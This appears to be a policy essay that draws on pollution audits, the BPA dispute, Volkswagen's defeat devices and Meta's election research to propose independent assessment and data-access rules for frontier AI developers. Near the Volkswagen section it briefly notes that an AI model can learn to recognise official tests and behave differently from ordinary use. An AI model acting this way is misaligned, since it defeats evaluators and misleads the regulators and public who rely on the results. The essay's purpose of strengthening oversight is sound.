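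The fund would divide its money among assessments, grants for better methods, public reporting, administration and a protected reserve. The reserve would pay for replication, retesting and responses to incidents. Neither the developers nor the original assessor could veto this work, because they have the most to lose from it.

Kalkar and colleagues don't say how large the reserve should be. They would release the money only after documented signs of risk or problems with the evidence, whereas Gujarat's back-checks were random. An assessor that expects a second test only when something looks wrong can make one less likely by writing a report in which nothing looks wrong. The plan includes random quality reviews by the body that licenses IVOs, but reviewers who mainly examine an assessor's records could fail to notice that a reported test never took place.

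Spending part of the reserve on repeating randomly chosen tests would fill this gap. If the fund paid for 20 assessments a year at $2 million each, repeating four in full would add $8 million, or a fifth, to the $40 million cost. The largest developers could easily afford that.

If auditors bid on price, fees can also fall too low to cover the work, as many did in Gujarat before the experiment. Kalkar and colleagues warn against choosing auditors on price alone, but a fixed fee, as in the experiment, would be safer than letting price count at all.

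Universities could apply for the methods grants, and the plan suggests that academic laboratories could test whether evaluation methods work. For a second assessment, however, it proposes a panel of licensed IVOs. Academics did most of the checking in Gujarat and in the Six Cities reanalysis, and there is a good reason to use them for AI as well. An IVO that checks a rival's work this year may be checked by that rival next year, so each has a reason to be lenient. A university group that does no paid assessments would not have this problem.

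### Where the comparison fails

Pollution is much easier to measure than AI safety. The particulate limit in Gujarat was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the colleges used the same methods as the auditors. Two teams that ran the same virology test on the same AI model could also expect similar scores. But they might honestly disagree about whether a developer's safeguards were good enough.

Such disagreements weaken a back-check. In the earlier example, the second team repeated 20% of assessments and recognised half of the false reports. Suppose it also wrongly rejected 30% of the honest reports it checked. An honest assessor would then face an expected penalty of $600,000, compared with $1.18 million for a dishonest one. That $580,000 difference is less than half of what the assessor could gain by lying if the developer could still dismiss it. Bonuses for agreeing with the second team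 could also encourage assessors to guess what that team would say. Bonuses for accuracy therefore make sense for test scores that others can reproduce, but not for broad judgments about safety.

AI models are easier to retest than factories in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model, while a factory's pollution changes from day to day. But the second team would depend on the developer to save that copy and provide the same access, tools and settings that the first team had. Gujarat's back-checkers, by contrast, could arrive unannounced with their sampling equipment. A common fund can pay for a second test of an AI model, but it can't make the developer cooperate unless the law gives it that power.

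Random assignment also works better with many auditors. Forty-two audit firms took part in the first year of the experiment, while only a few organisations can assess a frontier model. Those organisations may need weeks to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to understand a client. A fund could assign an assessor to a developer for three years, for example, although the assessor would then have more time to become friendly with the developer.

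Even accurate reports may change little if nobody acts on them. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off utilities to about 10% of the plants at least once. Under the Illinois act, a bad audit won't keep a model off the market, so a developer would have less reason to respond than the Gujarat plants had.

In the Health Effects Institute's Six Cities reanalysis, university researchers had to open their files, as industry wanted. An AI assessment under the proposed fund would require the industry to open its own files, including valuable trade secrets. A public sponsor also typically supplies half the institute's budget, whereas Kalkar and colleagues want to spare taxpayers and would use public money only as a supplement. If a few developers supplied nearly all the money, a successful campaign to cut the levy could cripple the fund.

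The reanalysis took just over three years, from Harvard's request in April 1997 to the report in July 2000. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between new models from the leading developers, so a similar study would finish far too late to inform a decision about a release. It would suit questions that can wait longer for an answer, such as whether a model's score on a virology test predicts how much it would help someone in a real laboratory.

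## Manufacturers' tests and university findings on bisphenol A and Volkswagen

Regulators sometimes have tests from a manufacturer that show no problem and university research that shows one. American and European food regulators faced this conflict for years over bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in hard plastics and the linings of food cans, and they relied mainly on the industry's studies. But when engineers at West Virginia University found that two Volkswagen cars broke pollution limits on the road, California's air regulator pursued the matter until the company admitted cheating.

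### What Good Laboratory Practice requires

Companies usually supply the safety studies for their own chemicals, and often hire a commercial laboratory to run them. Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) is a set of legal rules for how a laboratory must run and record such a study. The rules cover animal care, equipment calibration, staffing, inspections, written protocols and raw data storage. An inspector should be able to trace a number in the final report back to the animal it came from.

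The rules were a response to fraud. *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* (Myers, vom Saal and colleagues, 2008) recounts that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first issued them in 1978, after a two-year investigation of private laboratories. One of the largest, Industrial Bio-Test, had doctored its data, and three of its staff later went to prison. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made 235 chemical companies re-examine more than 4,000 of the laboratory's tests. The scandal cast doubt on 15% of the pesticides approved in the United States.

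GLP makes it harder to invent results, as some of Gujarat's pollution auditors did. But it doesn't require a laboratory to use a sensitive or up-to-date test, so the laboratory can keep perfect records of an experiment that could not have detected the harm in question.

### Two industry studies and hundreds of academic ones

In 2008 the FDA issued a draft decision that BPA was safe at the levels people normally encounter. Both the FDA and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) gave special weight to two industry-funded Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) studies led by Rochelle Tyl of the research institute RTI International. The agencies had said they would consider all the evidence, but according to *Biomonitoring Studies Should Be Used by Regulatory Agencies*, their guidelines restricted them to a few GLP studies and excluded nearly 1,000 others.

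Myers and 35 co-authors, most of them academics, argued that the agencies had wrongly treated good record-keeping as a sign of good science. Much of their case concerned the positive control, a substance known to cause the effect under study. BPA imitates the hormone oestrogen, so a laboratory gives some animals a real oestrogen to check that the test works. If those animals don't react, the experiment can't show that BPA is harmless. In two earlier industry-funded GLP studies, neither of them by Tyl, the positive control had no effect, and a US government panel rejected both studies as unusable.

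In Tyl's mouse study the positive control did work, but only at a high dose. Myers and colleagues calculated that mice this insensitive wouldn't react to BPA at anything near the doses people receive. They also noticed that the untreated mice's prostates weighed over 70% more than other laboratories had reported for similar animals, and suspected that Tyl's staff had included some surrounding tissue in the weight. GLP wouldn't necessarily prevent either problem.

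Tyl (2009), in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation*, replied that her critics hadn't discussed the different roles of exploratory and guideline studies. Exploratory studies look for effects nobody has seen before. Guideline studies use standard methods and outcomes so that regulators can compare chemicals. Her critics didn't want to abolish GLP. In *Good Laboratory Practices*, a reply to other defenders of the rules, Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009) accepted GLP's original purpose of preventing fraud but objected to regulators using it to decide which studies to believe.

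The argument was also about money. Vom Saal and Myers (2010) point out in *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices* that the chemical industry had paid for all of Tyl's research on BPA. They counted more than 200 government-funded animal studies that found significant effects at low doses, and no industry-funded studies that did. But industry tended to pay for standardised tests and governments for exploratory ones, so it is unclear from these counts whether the funding or the method explains the difference in results.

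### Reasons to distrust small academic studies

Regulators had reasonable grounds for caution. *Advancing human health risk assessment*, a 2019 conference paper, lists problems regulators face when they try to combine academic studies with GLP ones, including low statistical power, selective reporting, impure chemicals, missing details, and outcomes with no clear connection to disease.

Selective reporting can be a serious problem even when everyone is honest. Suppose a laboratory compares treated and untreated mice on 20 unrelated outcomes, and counts as an effect any difference that would occur by chance only 5% of the time. If the chemical does nothing, the chance of finding at least one effect is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the laboratory publishes only that effect, readers cannot know about the other 19 outcomes. Two hundred positive studies are therefore weaker evidence than they seem,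 unless several laboratories found the same effect at similar doses.

Low statistical power makes this worse. A study with eight mice in each group can detect only a large effect, so small studies that report an effect tend to exaggerate it. A regulator may also have to defend a ban against a company's lawyers, which is easier with complete raw data than with a short journal article.

Myers and colleagues reply that publicly funded research goes through its own checks. Experts review the proposal, other experts review the article, and rival laboratories try to repeat the result. Myers and colleagues cite BPA findings that other laboratories had repeated, and complain that the FDA seemed to judge each study without considering whether others had confirmed it. This complaint is hard to answer. An agency worried about small samples can check each study's sample size, and GLP compliance is a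 poor substitute for doing so.

### The joint CLARITY-BPA programme

American agencies tried to settle the dispute by having both sides study the same animals. The FDA, the National Toxicology Program and the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences created CLARITY-BPA for this purpose in 2010. *NIEHS/FDA CLARITY-BPA research program update* (2015) describes the programme's core study, which an FDA laboratory ran under Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rules, measuring the standard outcomes that regulators use. Staff gave BPA directly to newborn rats by tube, because little of it reaches them through their mothers' milk. They also checked the cages and other housing materials for stray BPA, which could have contaminated the untreated animals.

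University researchers with government grants then looked for effects that standard tests don't cover. According to *Scientific discrepancies in European regulatory proposals on endocrine disruptors* (2021), they received blinded samples, so they didn't know which animals had been given BPA. This addressed several of the regulators' worries, because the academics now had well-documented animals and their expectations could not influence the measurements.

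The core study found no consistent effects at low doses. Its positive control worked, so it avoided the problem that had ruined the two earlier industry studies. At the highest dose, 25,000 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day, it found a possible link between bisphenol A and lesions in the reproductive tract of females and the pituitary gland of males. That dose is at least 50,000 times typical dietary exposure.

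The academic results were mixed. *A comprehensive review on the carcinogenic potential of bisphenol A* (2021) cites a team led by Prins that concluded BPA could increase the risk of prostate cancer in ageing animals. Another team, led by Li, found no significant change in the make-up of the rats' immune cells. Li's result is some evidence that academic researchers publish negative findings when they take part in a programme like this.

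Each side could keep its original view. *Scientific discrepancies* treats the core study as evidence against low-dose effects, since a well-run experiment with a working control didn't find them. Someone persuaded by Myers and colleagues could answer that the core study measured the wrong outcomes and that Prins's team measured a better one. Sharing the rats removed many technical reasons for disagreeing, but the two sides still disagreed about what counts as harm.

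The government paid for CLARITY-BPA's core study, yet its result was much closer to Tyl's than to those of most academic studies. Industry funding therefore can't fully explain the earlier pattern, and the choice of method probably mattered a great deal. The results took a long time. *Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights* (2025) dates the draft core report to 2018 and the final compendium to 2021, eleven years after the programme began.

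### Europe's new limit for BPA

Before EFSA changed its limit for BPA, it changed its review method. For its latest review, it wrote a protocol in advance and consulted the public on it. Science Media Centre Spain (2023) reports that the review covered 800 new studies. *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health* (Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues, 2023), the panel's opinion, explains how EFSA appraised individual studies, grouped related outcomes, and judged how likely it was that BPA caused each effect. EFSA could calculate a limit only from effects it considered "likely" or "very likely". It counted the academic CLARITY-BPA studies as evidence alongside the core study.

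This is a much better rule than asking whether a laboratory followed GLP, and the results of applying it didn't always support the academics. The panel thought effects on the immune system and on some animal behaviour were likely. It found the evidence on prostate tissue inconsistent and rated an effect there only "as likely as not". It judged a link between BPA and impaired brain development not likely, based on the human studies.

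The most sensitive effect was an increase in Th17 cells, a type of immune cell involved in inflammation, in mice. To calculate the limit, the panel started with 530 nanograms per kilogram of body weight a day, a cautious estimate of the dose at which the number of these cells clearly rises. Because mice get rid of BPA much faster than people do, a person needs only about 1.55% of a mouse's dose to have the same exposure in the blood. The panel therefore multiplied 530 by 0.0155 to get 8.2 nanograms, divided that by a safety factor of 50 to get 0.16, and rounded the result to 0.2. The safety factor included an extra factor of 2 because the panel estimated a 57–73% chance that some other effect occurs at an even lower dose.

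EFSA's previous limit, set in 2015, was 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per day, 20,000 times the new one. EFSA based the 2015 limit on changes in kidney weight in Tyl's mouse study. For someone who weighs 70 kilograms, the safe daily amount fell from 280 micrograms to 14 nanograms. EFSA estimated that Europeans consume 100 to 1,000 times the new limit.

Other official bodies objected. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) attributed its disagreement with EFSA mainly to differences in scientific approach, and the two agencies had to publish a joint report on it (EFSA and EMA, 2023). The food safety commission of the German Research Foundation complains in *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A* (2024) that nobody knows what an increase in Th17 cells in a mouse's spleen means for its health, how BPA causes the increase, or whether it also happens in people. The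 commission adds that regulators have proposed five limits since 2006, the highest 250,000 times the lowest.

Germany's risk assessment institute, the BfR, also disagreed with EFSA, as *EFSA Significantly Lowers Tolerable Daily Intake of BPA; BfR Disagrees* reports. But the BfR's limit of 200 nanograms is 20 times stricter than EFSA's old one, so it too thought the old limit was too high. Regulators in North America, Australia and Asia still consider current exposure safe, according to *Determining a NOAEL*. The European Commission sided with EFSA and in December 2024 adopted a ban on BPA in most materials that touch food.

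The academics were probably right that the earlier limits were too high, but it is much less certain that the right limit is 0.2 nanograms. A regulator that had kept excluding their work could not have determined whether either claim was true.

### The EU's transparency law of 2019

A separate dispute, over the weedkiller glyphosate, led the EU to change how EFSA receives industry studies through Regulation 2019/1381, which has applied since March 2021. A company that wants approval for a product such as a pesticide or food additive still chooses and pays the laboratory, but it must notify EFSA of each study it commissions to support the application. If it leaves one out without good reason, EFSA can't treat the application as valid until the company corrects the omission.

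This makes it harder for a company to commission five studies and submit only the most flattering one. Chatbot developers had a similar choice when LM Arena let them test private variants of their models. A register in which developers recorded each safety test before running it would deal with the same problem for frontier models.

EFSA must also publish the studies, apart from confidential details such as manufacturing processes, and ask the public whether other relevant evidence exists. University toxicologists can therefore check a company's data while EFSA is still assessing it. Companies keep their intellectual property rights, so a rival can't simply copy a published study into its own application.

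Finally, the Commission can ask EFSA to commission EU-funded verification studies of evidence that EFSA has used. These resemble the back-checks in Gujarat, except that they aren't random. The law reserves them for exceptional cases of serious controversy or conflicting results. They would suit a dispute like the one over BPA, where the conflict is already known. They are less useful against a false study that nobody has questioned, and they depend on the Commission being willing to ask for them.

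### West Virginia University's road tests

The Volkswagen case began with an effort by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group. Researchers had found that European diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory, and the ICCT wanted to show European lawmakers that diesels built for America's stricter limits did better. It approached West Virginia University in November 2012. *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016), the university team's own account, gives the team's proposed budget as about $193,662 and the amount it received as about $69,387.

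Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, which they call Vehicles A, B and C in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. They rented the Jetta and the BMW from two agencies and got the Passat from a private owner. Between March and May 2013, they drove each car along five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road, with portable measuring equipment on board. They also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 kilometres on a trip between Los Angeles and Seattle.

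The team had planned to work in West Virginia and Florida, but moved to southern California because they could find suitable cars there. The move also let them use the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air regulator. Staff there ran the two Volkswagens through the official test on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place. CAFEE (2019), the university's engine research centre, later acknowledged that serendipity had played "a major role" in the project.

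| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road | Official laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit, but about 10 times the limit on the mountain road | Not tested |

The comparison was convincing because the same two cars had passed in the laboratory and failed on the road. The team also ran its portable equipment alongside CARB's instruments to check that they agreed. The BMW, much like a positive control, showed that a diesel car could meet the limit on most of these routes. Still, Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars and didn't accuse anyone of cheating.

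*EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that American carmakers test their own vehicles again after they go on sale, while the EPA tests only a few dozen cars a year. Neither check revealed Volkswagen's defeat devices. European governments did more testing before cars went on sale, but they missed the devices too. Regulators had known about this kind of cheating since the 1970s, and the EPA had accused Volkswagen of it in 1973.

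### How California's regulator followed up

Volkswagen's plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice describes how the cars' software cheated on official tests by recognising their published patterns of speed and acceleration. The software switched on the full pollution controls during the tests and reduced them in normal driving. Engineers later made it check for movement of the steering wheel as well, because nobody steers a car on a dynamometer.

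Some Volkswagen employees learned of the university's results in March 2014. CARB, working with the EPA, asked the company increasingly detailed questions and ran more of its own tests. Volkswagen's managers decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. Their staff blamed driving patterns and technical faults, offered repairs, and announced a voluntary recall that December. Because the university had tested only three cars, regulators might have accepted these excuses if CARB hadn't been able to test cars itself.

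CARB and the EPA could also keep new models off the market, and they threatened not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels. On 19 August 2015, a Volkswagen employee disobeyed his superiors and told CARB that some cars treated their emissions differently during tests. On 3 September, the company formally admitted installing a "defeat device", the legal term for software that does this. The EPA announced the violation two weeks later, about a year and a half after the company had learned of the results.

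CARB was less successful with Volkswagen's larger engines, which its subsidiary Audi had designed. In January 2015 it refused to approve the 2016 models until Audi confirmed that they didn't have the same problem, although it needed a measurement rather than the manufacturer's word. Audi's staff gave a false assurance on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day. The Congressional Research Service reports that the EPA started testing every recent diesel model after Volkswagen's admission, and that in November the agency accused the company of cheating with the larger engines too.

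Volkswagen agreed in June 2016 to a partial settlement of $14.7 billion, most of it to buy back cars. It later pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to a $2.8 billion penalty, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy*. CARB introduced tougher testing for diesel cars. CAFEE said that the ICCT started the work, the university investigated, and CARB "carried the torch".

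### Why the two cases ended differently

The most important difference between the cases was whether the two sides agreed on what to measure. The law limited nitrogen oxides to 0.07 grams per mile for these cars, and Volkswagen couldn't argue that 35 times as much was harmless. It could argue only about the driving conditions, since American law didn't require cars to pass a road test. With BPA, the two sides disagreed about which animals to use, which organs to examine and whether a change in immune cells counted as harm, so an academic could find a real effect and still not persuade a regulator that it mattered.

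The university's Volkswagen findings depended on researchers being free to buy the product. If they had needed Volkswagen's permission, the company could have refused or supplied a specially prepared car. But toxicologists could buy BPA just as easily, so a difference in access doesn't explain why regulators ignored them.

The regulators' ability to repeat the test explains part of the difference between the two cases. CARB already had the two cars' results from its own laboratory and could test more cars within weeks, so it didn't have to decide whether to trust West Virginia University. To test BPA again, the FDA's scientists and their partners needed a two-year experiment on rats and most of a decade to report it, and afterwards the two sides disagreed about what the results meant. CARB also controlled a certificate that Volkswagen badly wanted.

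Funding matters less in this comparison than one might expect. Volkswagen could have called the university's work biased because the ICCT, which campaigned for cleaner transport, paid for it. That objection would have been pointless once CARB had seen the same discrepancy.

### Which of these conditions hold for frontier models

There is little agreement on what to measure in AI. No law sets a maximum score on a virology test or limits how often a model may try to get around a barrier. Illinois will require developers to follow the thresholds they choose and publish, which gives outsiders something to test against. The dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 resembled the one over BPA, because the two sides disagreed less about what Amazon's researchers had found than about whether it was dangerous.

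Researchers can buy access to released models, but this gives them less freedom than renting a car gave the researchers who tested Volkswagen's diesels. Volkswagen didn't know that they were driving a Jetta up a mountain with measuring equipment in the back. An AI developer can see the prompts in a black-box test, and can close the researcher's account or change the model overnight. Open-weight models are much closer to the Jetta in this respect, because researchers can keep a copy that the developer can't alter. Nobody outside a company can buy access to the models it keeps for internal use, which include some of the most powerful systems.

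Regulators' ability to repeat a test varies. The EU's AI Office can require access to a model and test it itself. In the United States, the Commerce Department's testing centre examines frontier models, but it can't withhold certification, because developers don't need any. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 but never published a test confirming Amazon's finding, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had repeated the test, as CARB did, or relied on Amazon's report.

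Volkswagen took about 17 months to confess, and its cars were still on the road when it did. Developers replace AI models so quickly that a dispute that long would probably outlast the model in question. A regulator could still penalise the developer for misleading it, as the United States did with Volkswagen.

Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to recognise a test, but an AI model can learn to do this without anyone intending it. University researchers could look for differences in behaviour by giving a model tasks that resemble ordinary work and comparing the results with the official ones. For the comparison to be as convincing as West Virginia's, both tests would need to use the same version of the model, with the same settings and filters. CARB made this possible for cars by testing two ordinary Volkswagens on its own dynamometer. An AI regulator could do the same by running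 the official tests on the version that customers use and requiring the developer to keep that version available while a university group runs its own tests.

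## Outside researchers at Meta and the European right to platform data

*Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research* points out that academics who study other industries can often generate their own data, while social media companies have exclusive access to theirs. West Virginia's engineers could rent a Volkswagen to test, for example, but outside researchers can't generate Facebook's records of what its users saw. Academics can get such records in two ways. They can accept a company's terms, as one group did to study Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Since October 2025, they can also apply to a European regulator, which can order a company to provide the data. Frontier AI developers similarly control access to their unreleased models and internal records.

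### How Meta set up the election study

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, announced the study in August 2020. Professors Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team. Both chaired committees of Social Science One, a consortium that Facebook had co-founded to give academics access to its data. They chose 15 more researchers, and Facebook (2020) said it had no part in the selection.

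Meta paid for the study, including the surveys and the payments to participants. The academics and their universities took no money from Meta, even for student assistants. This protected them from an obvious conflict of interest but limited their access to data. Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which lets them handle raw data. The election team refused to do this, so Meta's staff collected the platform data and ran most of the first analyses. The academics checked the code, watched results over shared screens, and repeated some of the analyses on Meta's secure system after Meta removed identifying details. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed the participants.

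The academics had final say over each paper's analysis plan and text, and they registered the plans before they had the data. Meta could review a finished paper and remove confidential or personal information, but it couldn't block the results. The academics therefore had better publication rights than most of the evaluators inside OpenAI have. However, Meta could reject a proposed study on legal, privacy or practical grounds.

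### What the experiments found

Facebook invited 14.6 million users to take part in the research, and 193,880 (1.3%) joined. The researchers then changed what some participants saw and compared them with others. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises the main experiments.

| Change | Participants | Effect on what people saw or did | Effect on political attitudes |
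|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, instead of Facebook's or Instagram's ranking, for three months | About 23,400 on Facebook and 21,400 on Instagram | Much less time on both platforms; on Facebook, over two-thirds more untrustworthy content as a share of the feed | No significant change in polarisation |
| No reshared posts for three months | About 23,400 on Facebook | Less political news | No significant change in polarisation; some loss of news knowledge |
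| About a third less content from like-minded sources for three months | 23,377 on Facebook | Less uncivil language and less content from repeat sources of misinformation | No measurable change on eight measures |
| Account switched off for six weeks | 19,857 on Facebook and 15,585 on Instagram | Less political participation, mainly online | Almost no change in polarisation |

These were good experiments. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced like-minded content to 36.2% of what participants saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. They had enough participants to rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on any of their eight measures, so they probably didn't miss a big change.

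The results don't show what would happen if Facebook changed everyone's feed. Participants with a chronological feed still saw posts that their friends had found through the ranked feed and shared. Three months is also a short time, and attitudes may be especially hard to shift during a presidential campaign.

Some findings were less favorable to Meta. A study of political news among 208 million American users found that liberals and conservatives saw largely separate news, and that most sources of misinformation had mainly conservative audiences. People who left Facebook for six weeks felt slightly better than people who left for one. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *US 2020 Election Study* reports an improvement in mood of 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram.

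Meta emphasised the results on polarisation. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, its president of global affairs, Clegg (2023), wrote that the results added to research showing little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarisation. Hardly any serious researchers had claimed that these features alone did. Meta had wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out, but held it back after Stroud and Tucker objected.

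### "Independence by Permission"

Meta and the academics invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to watch the project and judge its independence. He took no pay from Meta. He spent over 500 hours in meetings, conducted 41 interviews and read drafts and internal documents. In "Independence by Permission", published in *Science* in 2023, he called the studies rigorous and trustworthy. But he concluded that the academics had been independent only because Meta allowed it, and he advised against using the project as a model for others.

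Wagner explained his reasons to Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Some academics wanted to invent new versions of the feed and test whether they reduced polarisation. Meta refused, so the team could study only Facebook's existing features.

The academics also had trouble finding out which data existed. Meta refused one team's request for data on who followed whom. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, an academic said it was a pity they hadn't had the network data. A Meta researcher replied that they could have used a different kind of network data, which another team on the project was working with. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more.

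Meta's researchers suggested first finishing the papers on the platform experiments, which they expected to have the smallest effects, and the academics agreed. This order had an innocent reason, since those experiments needed less data preparation and suited a leading journal. But it also meant that the first headlines were about how little Facebook had changed people's minds.

None of this proves bad faith, and Wagner saw Meta's researchers give generous advice on methods. The academics did control their conclusions, but they couldn't ask for data they didn't know about. Evaluators at OpenAI who can't talk freely to staff have the same problem.

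Permission can also end, and Tech Policy Press reports that Meta had no comparable partnership for the 2024 election. Even when researchers have permission, the data may be flawed. An earlier Social Science One dataset left out almost half of Facebook's American users, those whose politics Facebook couldn't detect. According to *Identifying and addressing data asymmetries so as to enable (better) science*, at least 110 researchers had received the dataset before Meta acknowledged the mistake.

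### The dispute over 63 emergency changes

The most serious challenge to the results came from researchers outside the project. The chronological-feed experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. During that time, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ordinary feed to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these changes had altered the feed the control group saw, and that the published study hadn't reported them.

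Using a separate Meta dataset on views of news links, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of those views fell by around 24% from 3 November. The original study had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and some of that difference may have come from the emergency measures.

The drop covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the emergency measures caused all of it, a rough calculation suggests they reduced untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by about 13% over the whole experiment. Without them, the ranked feed would have contained about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, instead of 41% less. The two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, and a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the measures' effect, so the correction could be larger. Facebook's normal ranking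 probably still filtered out some untrustworthy content, but the study overstated how much.

Meta said it had been open with the researchers about the measures. Wagner told Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers hadn't discussed them much, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. The study's team replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time, and had warned that another algorithm might give different results. They stood by their overall conclusions. Thorp thought no correction was necessary, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, but he published an editorial so that readers would know of the concern.

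The paper's general warning was accurate but not very useful to readers who didn't know that the algorithm had changed. There is no evidence that Meta made the changes to improve the study's results, and it had a good reason to make them during a disputed election. But Meta didn't have to register changes to its feed in advance, as the researchers had done with their plans. Bagchi and colleagues note that a company that knew it was being studied could adjust its product to look better.

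Two of the academics on the project, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), later rejected the charge that they had let Meta control how they coded their variables, in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*. Their critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate. Nyhan and colleagues, for example, used an internal Facebook classifier to decide which users were conservative. They compared its output with participants' descriptions of their own politics, which is a reasonable check, but outsiders without the classifier couldn't repeat the study.

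### How Article 40 works

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, gives researchers two separate rights to some of this data. Both apply to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated because they have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Paragraph 12 lets researchers get data that is already public, such as posts and view counts, and they needn't work for a university. Paragraph 4 covers non-public data, but only for "vetted researchers".

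Suppose a Dutch university team wants to know whether TikTok recommends more dieting videos to teenagers who have already watched one. To use paragraph 4, the team must meet seven conditions:

- It must belong to a research organisation.
- It must be independent of commercial interests.
- It must disclose who funds the project.
- It must be able to keep the data secure and protect personal information.
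- It must show that the data it wants is necessary and proportionate.
- Its research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to public health or elections, or the measures platforms take against them.
- It must promise to publish its results free of charge within a reasonable time.

The team applies through a Commission website, either to its national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, or directly to the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base. TikTok is based in Ireland, so if the team applies at home, the Dutch coordinator makes an initial assessment and the Irish one, Coimisiún na Meán, decides. Coimisiún na Meán has 80 working days to decide. *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), which it published, states that it is the deciding coordinator for 15 of the 25 designated services.

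If the team succeeds, the coordinator sends TikTok a formal request. TikTok then has 15 days to ask for changes, but only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it does, it must also propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the same purpose. The coordinator has 15 days to rule on the proposal.

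The coordinator also decides how the team will get access. It might let the team download anonymised records, or require the team to analyse more sensitive ones inside a secure system that nothing can leave without a check. A 2025 European Union regulation requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data and suggest suitable access conditions. The catalogues needn't be complete, and researchers may ask for unlisted data. This partly addresses the problem Wagner described, although researchers still have to guess what a catalogue leaves out.

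Article 40 doesn't give TikTok a right to review the team's paper before publication. The coordinator can end the team's access if the team stops meeting the conditions. Mondaq describes this power as part of an unusual need for continuing oversight.

### Article 40's record so far

The application website opened on 28 October 2025, and one team applied for TikTok data that day. Two of the team's members had taken part in a pilot on the new procedure. On 19 February 2026, the Irish regulator told the team that it had failed five of the seven conditions, according to a team member's account in DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). One refusal isn't much evidence about the whole scheme, but an inexperienced team would probably find the process at least as hard.

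By 19 May 2026, coordinators had received 49 applications, most of them for social media data. That day the Commission and coordinators met the platforms to prepare for the first data requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). This suggests that almost seven months after the website opened, no platform had yet been required to hand over non-public data.

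The right to public data is older and has led to more enforcement. In February 2025 a Berlin court issued an interim order requiring X to give Democracy Reporting International, a civil-society group, access to public data about the German election. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for obstructing researchers' access to public data, using misleading account badges and keeping a poor advertising archive. It has also accepted binding commitments from the shopping site AliExpress and opened several other proceedings.

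Casas, Dagher and O'Loughlin (2025), in *How do we get platforms to share data with independent researchers?*, argue that platforms have strong incentives to comply only partly, or not at all, even when the law is clear. The case against X supports their argument, but it also shows why a legal right is worth having. The academics in the election study had nobody to complain to when Meta turned down their request for network data.

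### Could the same right apply to frontier models?

Some of a frontier developer's records are much like a platform's. Chatbot logs contain personal data, which a secure system could protect in the same way. A university team could use them to find out how often a chatbot told people who described chest pain to see a doctor. Records of when the developer changed a model or its filters would be even easier to share, because they needn't contain user data. Researchers would have learned about the hidden limits in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from a public list of such changes, just as a list of Facebook's emergency measures would have helped the election team.

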